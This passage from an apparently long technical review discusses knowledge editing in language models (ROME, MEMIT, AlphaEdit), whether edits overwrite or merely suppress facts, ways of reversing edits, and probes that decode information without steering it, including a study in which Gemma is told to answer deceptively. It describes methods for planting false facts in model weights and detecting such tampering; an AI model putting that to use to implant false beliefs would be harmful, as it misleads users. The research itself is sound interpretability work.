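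Oskin therefore recommends editing in the last third of the model, and used a single spare unit of an MLP block to make the model predict word B after word A. Oskin set the unit's key from the layer's average input at word A and its value from word B's direction in the unembedding matrix, without optimisation. The edit raised B from rank 578 to first where A occurred but barely changed its rank elsewhere, and the model's prediction loss on other text rose by only a quarter of one percent.

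In a comparison at layer 10, getting B into the top ten this way increased prediction loss by a fortieth as much as a rank-one update with the same kind of unoptimised value did. ROME with its usual optimised value put B first, but increased the loss much more.

This advice doesn't apply to facts like France's capital. An "after A, say B" edit takes effect at the token where the model makes its prediction, so the vector should reach the output unchanged. An edit at "France" has to change the word predicted after "is", which it can do only if attention carries its effect from "France" to "is". A fact edit therefore needs the spreading that Oskin treats as a drawback, and it may also need some of the transformation by later layers. Oskin's test also used random pairs of common words and no paraphrases, so it doesn't show that a single unit could replace a fact about a subject.

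### Could a lens choose the layer?

If causal tracing can't identify the layer to edit for a particular fact, a lens might. No study seems to have correlated a fact's crystallization layer with the success of edits at different layers. Researchers who choose a layer for each fact have used other signals. For example, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose MLP activations respond most strongly to the fact, and also edits its two neighbours. *STEAM* (2025) applies the logit lens to edited models, but uses it to examine the result of an edit rather than to choose the layer.

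Hase and colleagues' design would suit this question well. It would involve measuring each fact's crystallization layer, editing the fact at every layer, and testing how much the lens measurement improves a regression that already includes the edited layer. It may add little, because studies usually measure crystallization at the final token, while ROME edits the subject token, and answers tend to become readable well above the layers where editors like MEMIT work best. The lens would be more likely to help on two-step questions, where the depth of the edit matters more and a single ROME edit usually fails.

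## Reading the model again after a weight edit

A weight edit that makes a model name Tokyo as the capital of France may have replaced the link to Paris, or it may only have added a stronger link that outweighs it, as Nanda argues ROME does. The usual scores can't distinguish these cases because they mostly measure which answer ranks higher. Researchers have therefore examined edited models with lenses and causal tests. The old fact usually seems to remain somewhere in the model, but it is much less clear whether it remains in the edited matrix.

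### A different path to the answer

*STEAM* compares edited facts with ordinary facts that have the same answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to London, for example, the comparison facts might include that the Thames flows through London, provided the unedited model already gets that right. For 1,000 edits from CounterFact, the researchers applied the logit lens to the cells at the final token and tracked the probability of the shared answer.

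The probability rose gradually through the layers for ordinary facts, but for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. In GPT-J, the researchers also averaged the cells of the comparison facts at each layer and measured how similar the edited fact's cell was to that average. Above the edited layer, the similarity gradually declined, much as it did in the unedited model, where the same prompt still led to "Paris". So the edited fact produced "London" without its cells coming to resemble those of the model's other facts about London.

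*STEAM* concludes that an edit creates a shortcut to the new answer that bypasses the model's usual reasoning. To correct this, the researchers added a term to ROME's optimisation that pulls the edited cells towards the average. GPT-J's score on questions that need a further step rose from 32.4% to 37.0%. This is some evidence that the shortcut matters, but the model still failed most of those questions.

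Averaging may exaggerate the contrast between the two curves. The researchers made every ROME edit at layer 5, so any jumps that the edits cause will tend to line up. Ordinary facts could each become readable just as abruptly, but at different layers, and their average would still rise gradually. ROME also optimises its new vector until the new answer is very likely, so a sharp rise partly reflects the method's objective.

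The curves track only the new answer, which is the bigger limitation for judging whether the edit replaced the old one. They might look the same whether "Paris" has disappeared from the edited model or ranks just below "London".

### Bringing the old answer back

An edited model may still give the old answer when the prompt changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this "superficial editing" in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They test for it by putting text about the old answer before the prompt used for the edit. In their example, an edited model correctly names the new US president, but goes back to "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

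The added context took one of three forms: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often edited versions of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer. Without the added context, all three methods scored 100% on the edited prompt.

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
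|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These figures don't measure how often edits fail in general. To build the test set, Xie and colleagues edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and an older method, and kept the cases in which the context brought the old answer back. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select these cases, but its results still come from cases chosen for being hard.

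Some of the reversals may also have a simpler explanation. All three contexts name or describe the old answer, and a language model is quite likely to repeat a word that has just appeared in its input. A model that had completely lost the link between France and Paris might still output "Paris" after three sentences about Paris.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, made 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted an edit as successful only if the generated text contained the new answer and not the old one. The success rate was 90.9% with no context, 72.7% when a preceding sentence named only something related to the old answer, and 46.4% when it named the old answer itself. So copying the old answer from the context probably explains much of the loss, but not all of it.

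The related words themselves seem to matter. In a separate test with the context in the user's turn, edits succeeded 73.9% of the time with the related words and 85.2% of the time when random words replaced them.

Even this doesn't show that the original fact survives the edit. In one of their examples, the edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, and the prompt begins with a question about the iPhone. The logit lens shows "Apple" gradually emerging in the later layers, while "iPhone" receives more attention than any other word in the context. The model may be going from "iPhone" to "Apple" without using any stored information about Cook. One could test this by asking about the employer of an invented person after the same iPhone question. If "Apple" became just as likely, its return in the original example would be little evidence that the model still links Cook to Apple.

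Edited models also return to old answers when the prompt gives them less help. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an edited model sometimes states the new answer and then retracts it. For example, after an AlphaEdit change, LLaMA-3.1-8B places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then corrects itself to Paris. On direct questions, 4.1% to 29.3% of edits to this model ended in a retraction, depending on the editing method.

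Li and colleagues then made unedited models begin their replies with the new answer. These models retracted it more often than any edited model did, in up to 95.6% of cases. This may show only that an unedited model still stores the Eiffel Tower's real location and can output it, but Li and colleagues take it as proof that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. The lower retraction rates after real edits suggest that an edit weakens the old answer as well as changing the first words of the reply.

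### Where the old answer enters

Xie and colleagues combined patching with the logit lens to find out how context brings the old answer back. They ran the same edited model with and without the context, then copied one cell at a time from the run with context into the run without it.

The copied cells in the earlier layers at the subject token made the new answer less likely, and those in the later layers at the final token made the old answer more likely than the new one. Patching therefore located two places where the context has an effect, but it couldn't show what the copied cells contained.

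Through the logit lens, the new answer was harder to read at the subject token with the context than without it, especially between layers 5 and 15. But the old answer still ranked below the new one in the early layers. The context seems to interfere with the new association at the subject without restoring the old one there.

The researchers applied the lens at the final token to the vectors entering and leaving each layer's attention and MLP blocks. Some late attention layers, such as layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, made the old answer much more readable, while the MLP blocks made it less readable. Within those attention layers, a few heads produced outputs that decoded to the old answer.

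Xie and colleagues tested whether these heads had any effect by setting the heads' outputs to zero. In the ROME-edited model, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. They repeated the test with ROME and MEMIT edits in three models. The old answer became less likely each time, but on average it always remained more likely than the new one. The heads therefore account for only part of the reversal.

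This combines the two methods well, since the lens suggested which heads to remove and removing them confirmed that they mattered. But the results don't show where the heads get the old answer. A head that copies "Paris" from the added context and one that extracts it from the subject's cell would both decode to "Paris", and zeroing either would lower the probability of "Paris". Measuring how much each head attends to the context and to the subject would help distinguish the two.

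### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to reverse edits without changing the prompt. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Each zero removes the weight at that position in the matrix. The same mask had to work for thousands of edits.

For ROME, they used 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix. They trained a mask to make the old answer more likely than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's output close to the original's. They tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 edits.

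| Model and method | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top word as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is more likely than the new one. The mask also often restored the model's actual prediction, which is the stricter test in the last column. The mask wasn't trained on these edits, so it couldn't have memorised their old answers. It also reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA for ten kinds of relation that were missing from its training.

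Holmov and colleagues then kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights, although more than a third of edits still succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, since removing a tenth of a matrix might make editing harder whichever weights are removed.

Their explanation is that edits work by "overattention": the edit produces such a strong signal that later attention picks it up in place of the original fact. Using the logit lens, they measured how much each component added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the block edited by ROME added about 35 times as much as it did before the edit, and attention in later layers then added far more than usual. In LLaMA, the main increase came from attention in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases and left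 most of the later MLP contributions unchanged.

The measurements also fit a more ordinary explanation. If an edit writes "Tokyo" very strongly at "France", the attention that normally carries the answer to the final token will add more of "Tokyo" there. The lens measured what attention contributed to the answer, and that contribution can be large even when the attention pattern is normal.

### Does reversal prove suppression?

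Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. One problem with this inference is that ROME adds its update to the old matrix. Subtracting the update therefore restores the old matrix and everything it stored, whether the edit suppressed the fact or overwrote it.

In the two-number example from the previous section, let the first number of a value stand for "Paris" and the second for "Tokyo". The old matrix maps France's key to (1, 0). One edit could change the value to (0, 1), which contains no "Paris". Another could change it to (1, 3), which keeps all of "Paris" and adds a larger "Tokyo" component. The model answers "Tokyo" after either edit, and subtracting the update restores (1, 0) in both cases. Being able to reverse an edit therefore doesn't tell us whether it removed "Paris" or outweighed it.

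This objection applies most directly to Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who reversed ROME edits using only the edited weights in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and discarded the largest few. At best, this restored the unedited model's next word in about 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B.

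In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update (a cosine of 0.98), and discarding it alone restored 87% of the answers. Discarding this piece is very close to subtracting the edit. The result is useful for repairing a tampered model, and it shows that the edited weights still contain enough information to recover the old behaviour. But a rank-one update that stands out this clearly would be easy to remove even if it had fully replaced the old value.

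This objection applies less to the mask, because it sets weights to zero instead of restoring their old values. ROME had strongly changed only 18% of the weights the mask removed. Still, the mask leaves around nine-tenths of the matrix in place, and most of that comes from the original. Holmov and colleagues also found that zeroing the 30% of weights with the largest changes reversed more than 90% of edits, without any training.

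The objection doesn't apply to the reversals that Xie and colleagues produced, because they changed only the prompt and left the update in place. The main concern with those reversals is copying. Neither objection matters much for *STEAM*, which didn't look for the old answer.

### Facts in layers that nobody edited

The old answer may also come from layers that the edit didn't change, since several layers can contribute to the same fact. If the mask suppresses the edited block's output, these other layers may supply "Paris" again, even if the edited matrix has lost the fact completely.

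One of Holmov and colleagues' comparisons supports this. They zeroed the largest weights in the edited matrix, regardless of how much the edit had changed them. Zeroing about 40% of the matrix's weights in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in LLaMA, reversed 90% of edits. A matrix without its largest weights has probably lost much of what it stored, so it seems unlikely to have supplied the old answer in all of these cases. However, reversal only means that the old answer was more probable than the new one, and both may have been improbable.

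A useful control would be to zero the same block's output at "France" in the unedited model. If the model still answers "Paris", it doesn't need that block, so the return of "Paris" after masking is not evidence of what the edited matrix contains. If the unedited model can't answer "Paris" without the block but the edited, masked model can, the old fact must still be in the matrix.

This objection also applies to the late attention heads, because ROME and MEMIT didn't edit them and they may be passing on a fact from other unedited weights. It applies to the retractions too, since a model with a changed matrix still has many other facts that connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris.

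If unedited layers can still produce "Paris", the old fact survives outside the edited matrix, and the edit has not replaced it in the model as a whole. The claim that edits suppress facts is therefore fairly well supported for the whole model but unproven for the edited matrix.

In one measurement, the MLP blocks that MEMIT edited in GPT-2 XL added more to the scores of both the old and new answers than they had before the edit. This looks like the (1, 3) case, where the old value is still present alongside a stronger new one. But the old and new answers are usually words of the same kind, such as two cities, and a push towards "Rome" may also raise the score of "Paris" a little under the logit lens.

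Old answers can also persist when training can change every weight. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and then used ordinary fine-tuning to train them on a different answer. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both the old and the new one.

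Davidson and colleagues point out that the models' training included no signal that the old answer had become wrong. ROME has the same gap, because its optimisation aims for a high probability of "Tokyo" but doesn't train the model to reject "Paris" when someone suggests it. The usual tests for edits don't check whether the model rejects "Paris" either.

### What erasure would look like

If an edit had erased the link between France and Paris, the model should treat "Paris" much as it would if it had never learned the link. Silencing the edited layer should then produce some other answer, and context about the Eiffel Tower should make "Paris" no more likely for France than for an invented country. A lens should show no more trace of the old answer for France than for the invented country.

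A lens reading can more easily give evidence that a fact remains than establish that it was erased, because a lens can miss what a cell contains. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that facts meant for deletion were still readable in intermediate layers after training aimed at a deep layer.

Classifiers trained on the cells are a stricter test. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), these classifiers recovered the targeted knowledge from intermediate layers about 68% of the time after standard removal methods and 31.5% of the time after the paper's own method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. We would expect a result near chance if the knowledge had been erased, but a better classifier might still recover some of it.

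Retraining tests the weights more directly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which the models couldn't have guessed from the retraining facts. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, so the earlier training had mostly made the information harder to reach rather than removing it.

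The same design would work for weight edits. Researchers could change the capitals of fifty countries, retrain the model on the true capitals of half of them, and see whether the model also returns to the true capitals for the other half. Capitals may be a poor choice, though, because a model that had lost the fact about France could still infer "Paris" from stored facts about the French president or the Eiffel Tower. A fairer test would use facts that nothing else in the model implies.

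## Why reading and editing can give different answers

The output of a lens depends on the contents of a cell and how the lens decodes them, while the effect of an edit depends on how later layers use the cell. A fact can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A toy model with two copies of a fact is enough to produce all four combinations of passing and failing.

### A cell with two copies

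Suppose a prompt asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and one cell holds two copies of the answer, the numbers *a* and *b*. Each is +1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, and both start at +1. The layers above turn them into a score, and the model answers "Paris" if the score is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. Zero is a tie. The lens reads *b*, and a researcher tries to make the model answer "Rome" by changing *b* to −1.

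| Score | Lens reads | After flipping *b* | After flipping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| *a* | Paris | Paris | Rome |
| *a* + *b* | Paris | Tie | Rome |

If the score is *b*, the copy is both readable and editable. If the score is *a*, the lens still reads *b* correctly, but flipping *b* doesn't change the score. The same thing happens at the subject token after the handoff, except that the two copies are in different cells. Later tokens already hold the copy that the model uses, and the one at the subject is no longer used. "Texas" at the final token of the Dallas question may be another unused copy.

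The handoff also suggests that the best layer for editing should come before the best layer for reading. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found this order in models that handle several kinds of input. Steering worked best at one layer, trained classifiers read the information best at a later one, and the logit lens showed a definite word later still. The paper proposes that a representation is easiest to read once it is complete, while an edit also needs enough layers above it to amplify the change. A formula that multiplies these two factors picked the best steering layer in a Qwen model and came within one layer of it in Phi-4, but was less accurate for MiniCPM.

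If the score is *a* + *b*, flipping one copy produces a tie between Paris and Rome, so a researcher who measured only the fall in "Paris" would overrate the edit. Redundant paths have this effect, and Hochman and colleagues' minimal paths suggest that they are common for stored facts. The result also depends on the strength of the edit. Setting *b* to −3 makes the score −2 and gives "Rome", although *a* still stands for Paris. A strong edit can therefore succeed without changing the other copy, and a weak edit can fail even when the model uses the copy being edited.

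In the remaining combinations, the lens can't read the copy. Suppose the model stores Paris as (0, 1) and Rome as (0, −1), and the later layers rotate the cell a quarter-turn clockwise, as in the earlier example. The final score is the first number, so Paris reaches the output as (1, 0). The logit lens uses the first number before the rotation, which is 0, so it shows a tie. But replacing (0, 1) with (0, −1) makes the model answer "Rome", so the fact is editable without being readable. With a half-turn, the model would store Paris as (−1, 0), and the lens would give a clear but wrong answer, "Rome". If the later layers also made no use of the copy, it would be neither readable nor editable.

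A mismatch of coordinates like this could explain Batson's multiplication result, in which patches controlled the answer before the logit lens could read it.

### An edit can open an unused pathway

In the toy model, an edit succeeds only by changing something the model was already using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit to a real model can also produce exactly the intended answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

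Their example is a small network with three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*). The network multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so its output is always *x*. If *x* is +1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, the first number differs between the two cities but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both differs between the cities and affects the output.

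We can patch a Paris run along one direction, the diagonal that weights the first two numbers equally, using the value from a Rome run. The patch shifts both numbers by the same amount so that their sum matches the sum in the Rome run. That sum has to fall from 1 to −1, so each number falls by 1, and (1, 0, 1) becomes (0, −1, 1). The output is now 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which is "Rome". The third number, which normally carries the answer, hasn't changed. The edit worked because the first number differs between the cities and the second affects the output.

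MLP blocks in real models allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, a block's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent input directions, three-quarters of the total, have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that name two people and then repeat one of the names. One prompt describes Mary and John going shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name and that the MLP block at layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They ran it once inside that MLP block and once on the residual stream just above it.

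| Patch at the final token | Reduction in the gap between the names' scores | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole cell | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model now scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. The direction in the MLP block had a sizeable effect, but removing the part that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of it. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Even after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was a direction with a stronger effect.

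Stored facts in GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern. Patching one direction in an MLP block from a prompt about the Colosseum could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. The effect vanished without the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole block had almost no effect.

This is another possible explanation for why ROME works at layers where causal tracing finds little. Makelov and colleagues showed that, from layer 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction of the MLP block's activations. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001 in every case. A ROME edit may therefore create a new route to "Rome" in a block that never held the link to Paris. Such an edit still counts as a success, because a weight edit is supposed to change the model, but it is poor evidence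 of where the model stored the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the results simply reflect how a network spreads information over many numbers.

Their best argument uses the same small network. Everyone agrees that its third number carries the answer. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1), namely (0, −0.4, 0.8), doesn't affect the output, because the contributions of its second and third numbers cancel. Patching only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives a fifth of the full effect. A patch from Paris to Rome would then lower the output from 1 to 0.6 instead of −1, and the model would still answer "Paris". The test for an illusion therefore rejects the direction that the network uses.

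Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. They see a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers as a sign that the search for one failed. On the Eiffel Tower task, each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and never tested on others, so it may only make the model return the other prompt's answer. The disagreement is over how to interpret the results, since Wu and colleagues got almost the same numbers when they repeated the name task. Editing the residual stream changed 70% of answers, and editing the MLP block changed 4%.

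The reply shows that removing the ignored part isn't a reliable test by itself. But it doesn't account for the result with random weights, and an effect from patching one direction is still suspicious when patching the whole block has no effect. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that every block between two communicating parts of a model contains such a pair. An unused pathway seems the more likely explanation for the name task. The evidence from single pairs of facts is weaker, though the comparison with ROME covers many facts.

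The two sides now disagree less. Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Swaps on whole cells are less prone to this problem. Everything that lower layers have computed at a token passes through its residual stream, so no signal at that token can bypass the edit, as it can when the edit is to an MLP block. The J-lens directions also come from a fixed average rather than from a search for whatever changes the answer. A strong swap can still push a cell to values that never occur in ordinary runs, and later layers may then respond in ways they normally wouldn't.

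### Probes that read well and steer badly

A probe is trained on labelled examples to find a direction that predicts the label, whether or not the model uses that information. We should therefore expect some probes to be accurate but useless for editing. Three studies from late 2026 tested this.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked reading and editing at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. At each point, Xun trained a probe on the residual stream, added the probe's direction to the stream at the same place, and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same size.

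The probes were almost perfect from training step 1,000, the earliest point tested. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.99 in every model. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, the outputs' AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

Editing hardly worked. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random directions. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped significantly only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

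In Xun's results, the probe directions were readable throughout and never became lastingly causal. This simpler description fits the results better than Xun's conclusion that representations become readable before they become causal. Only one of the 48 combinations passed the threshold, and about two would pass by chance, so that success is weak evidence.

The edits may also have been too weak. Their largest effect on the answer score was 0.016, while random edits typically moved it by about 0.03 in the two largest models. Xun replies that stronger edits were no more effective, but copying the whole cell would show whether any edit there could change the answer. Oddly, a model can also represent the answer almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, when it can barely do the task, so the probe may have been reading some difference in the prompts. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave results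 in the same direction, with weaker effects.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into many simpler features, to find which features the probe depended on and which ones the model's answer was sensitive to.

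The two lists shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 0.24, while removing the shared ones shifted it by 0.05.

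The paper's title suggests a sharper split than its results do. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, so the probe had found something the model used. Choosing the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half also gave a smaller contrast (12.2% against 8.5%). A feature can line up closely with a probe and still matter little because it is rarely active. A selection that accounted for both activity and alignment with the probe changed 17.6% of answers with 16 features.

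Removing the features also biased the model towards "False" without making it answer correctly, so these edits were not targeted. In a set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Birth years in Llama

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain in *Pretty Linear Liars* how a probe can predict a fact accurately but work poorly for editing it. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the person's birth year from the cell at the last token of the name, after layer 8.

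To edit, they replaced the amount of the probe's direction in one person's cell with the amount from another person's. If the direction carries the birth year, replacing the value for someone born in the 1920s with the value for someone born in the 1980s should change the model's predicted decade to the 1980s. They compared an ordinary regression probe, a ridge probe (whose training penalises large weights) and DAS, which fits the direction so that the edit has the intended effect.

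| Direction | Reading error | Editing error | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squares. Always guessing the average year would give a reading error of 1. The editing error is in squared decades, so 13.7 corresponds to a typical miss of about 3.7 decades, the same as with no edit. The ordinary probe read the year most accurately, but editing with it had no effect. DAS produced the most accurate edits, though they still missed by about 2.5 decades, and it read the year poorly.

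The cause lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the cells by directions that vary independently, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of prompts and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for the ordinary probe. Suppose an important direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year. Another direction hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.0001 by chance. The ordinary probe gives the important direction a weight of 0.25 and the quiet one a weight of 1. With λ/n set to 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.0001. In a cell with 4,096 dimensions, many quiet directions can together dominate the ordinary probe, although changing them does nothing to the model's answer.

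Testing a probe on new examples reveals some of this problem. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama data, the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence, the ordinary probe still read better than the ridge probe on new data, even though its edits had almost no effect. Some quiet directions are reliably related to the answer even though the model doesn't use them.

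The ridge probe had an advantage because its penalty was the one that edited best from a range of values. The directions in the table were also fitted and tested on the same data. The large gap between the ordinary probe and the others is unlikely to depend on either choice, but the results for a stored fact come from one model and one kind of fact.

A probe can also accurately predict something other than its intended target. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had models reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could predict that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe of the same kind predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. This pattern did not hold in Qwen3-8B, where, with different questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier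 to read than the next candidate. The paper's causal tests failed their own checks, so it is unclear whether the models used either signal. Still, a probe that reads an answer just before the model writes it may be detecting only the next word, rather than the model's final answer.

### What a sound paired test needs

A paired test should read and edit the same cell, on the same facts and in the same model. Otherwise, an apparent conflict may only reflect a difference between two tokens. In Llama, for example, the causal effect peaks at the subject, while the answer is readable at the final token.

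A logit lens reading needs a control word of the same kind as the word being looked for. In their two-step questions, for example, Zahedi and colleagues also looked for wrong states. At the final token, a wrong state was in the top five for at most 16% of questions at any layer.

Researchers need to compare the edit with a random edit of the same size at the same place. They also need a ceiling, which they can get by copying the whole cell from a run that gives the intended new answer. If even the copy fails, the handoff may already have happened, or another cell may hold a second copy of the fact. Copying both cells at once can test for a second copy. If the whole-cell copy works and the swap doesn't, the cell matters but the swap's direction is wrong or its strength is too low. In a separate set of 20 pairs per task, Zahedi and colleagues' J-lens swaps achieved 79% of what the whole-cell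 copy did on capitals and 62% on the companies behind products.

Comparing an edit with the effect of copying the whole MLP block can also expose an unused pathway. An edit along one direction of the block is suspect if it changes the answer when copying the whole block doesn't. When researchers find a direction by training, they should also test it on facts that weren't used in the training. Wu and colleagues criticized the Eiffel Tower experiment for not doing this.

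Finally, the test should include answers that the edit shouldn't change, such as Germany's capital after a swap of France for Japan, or France's currency after a weight edit that changes its capital. Zahedi and colleagues didn't check unrelated answers, but the small reproduction of the France-to-China swap included a question about Germany.
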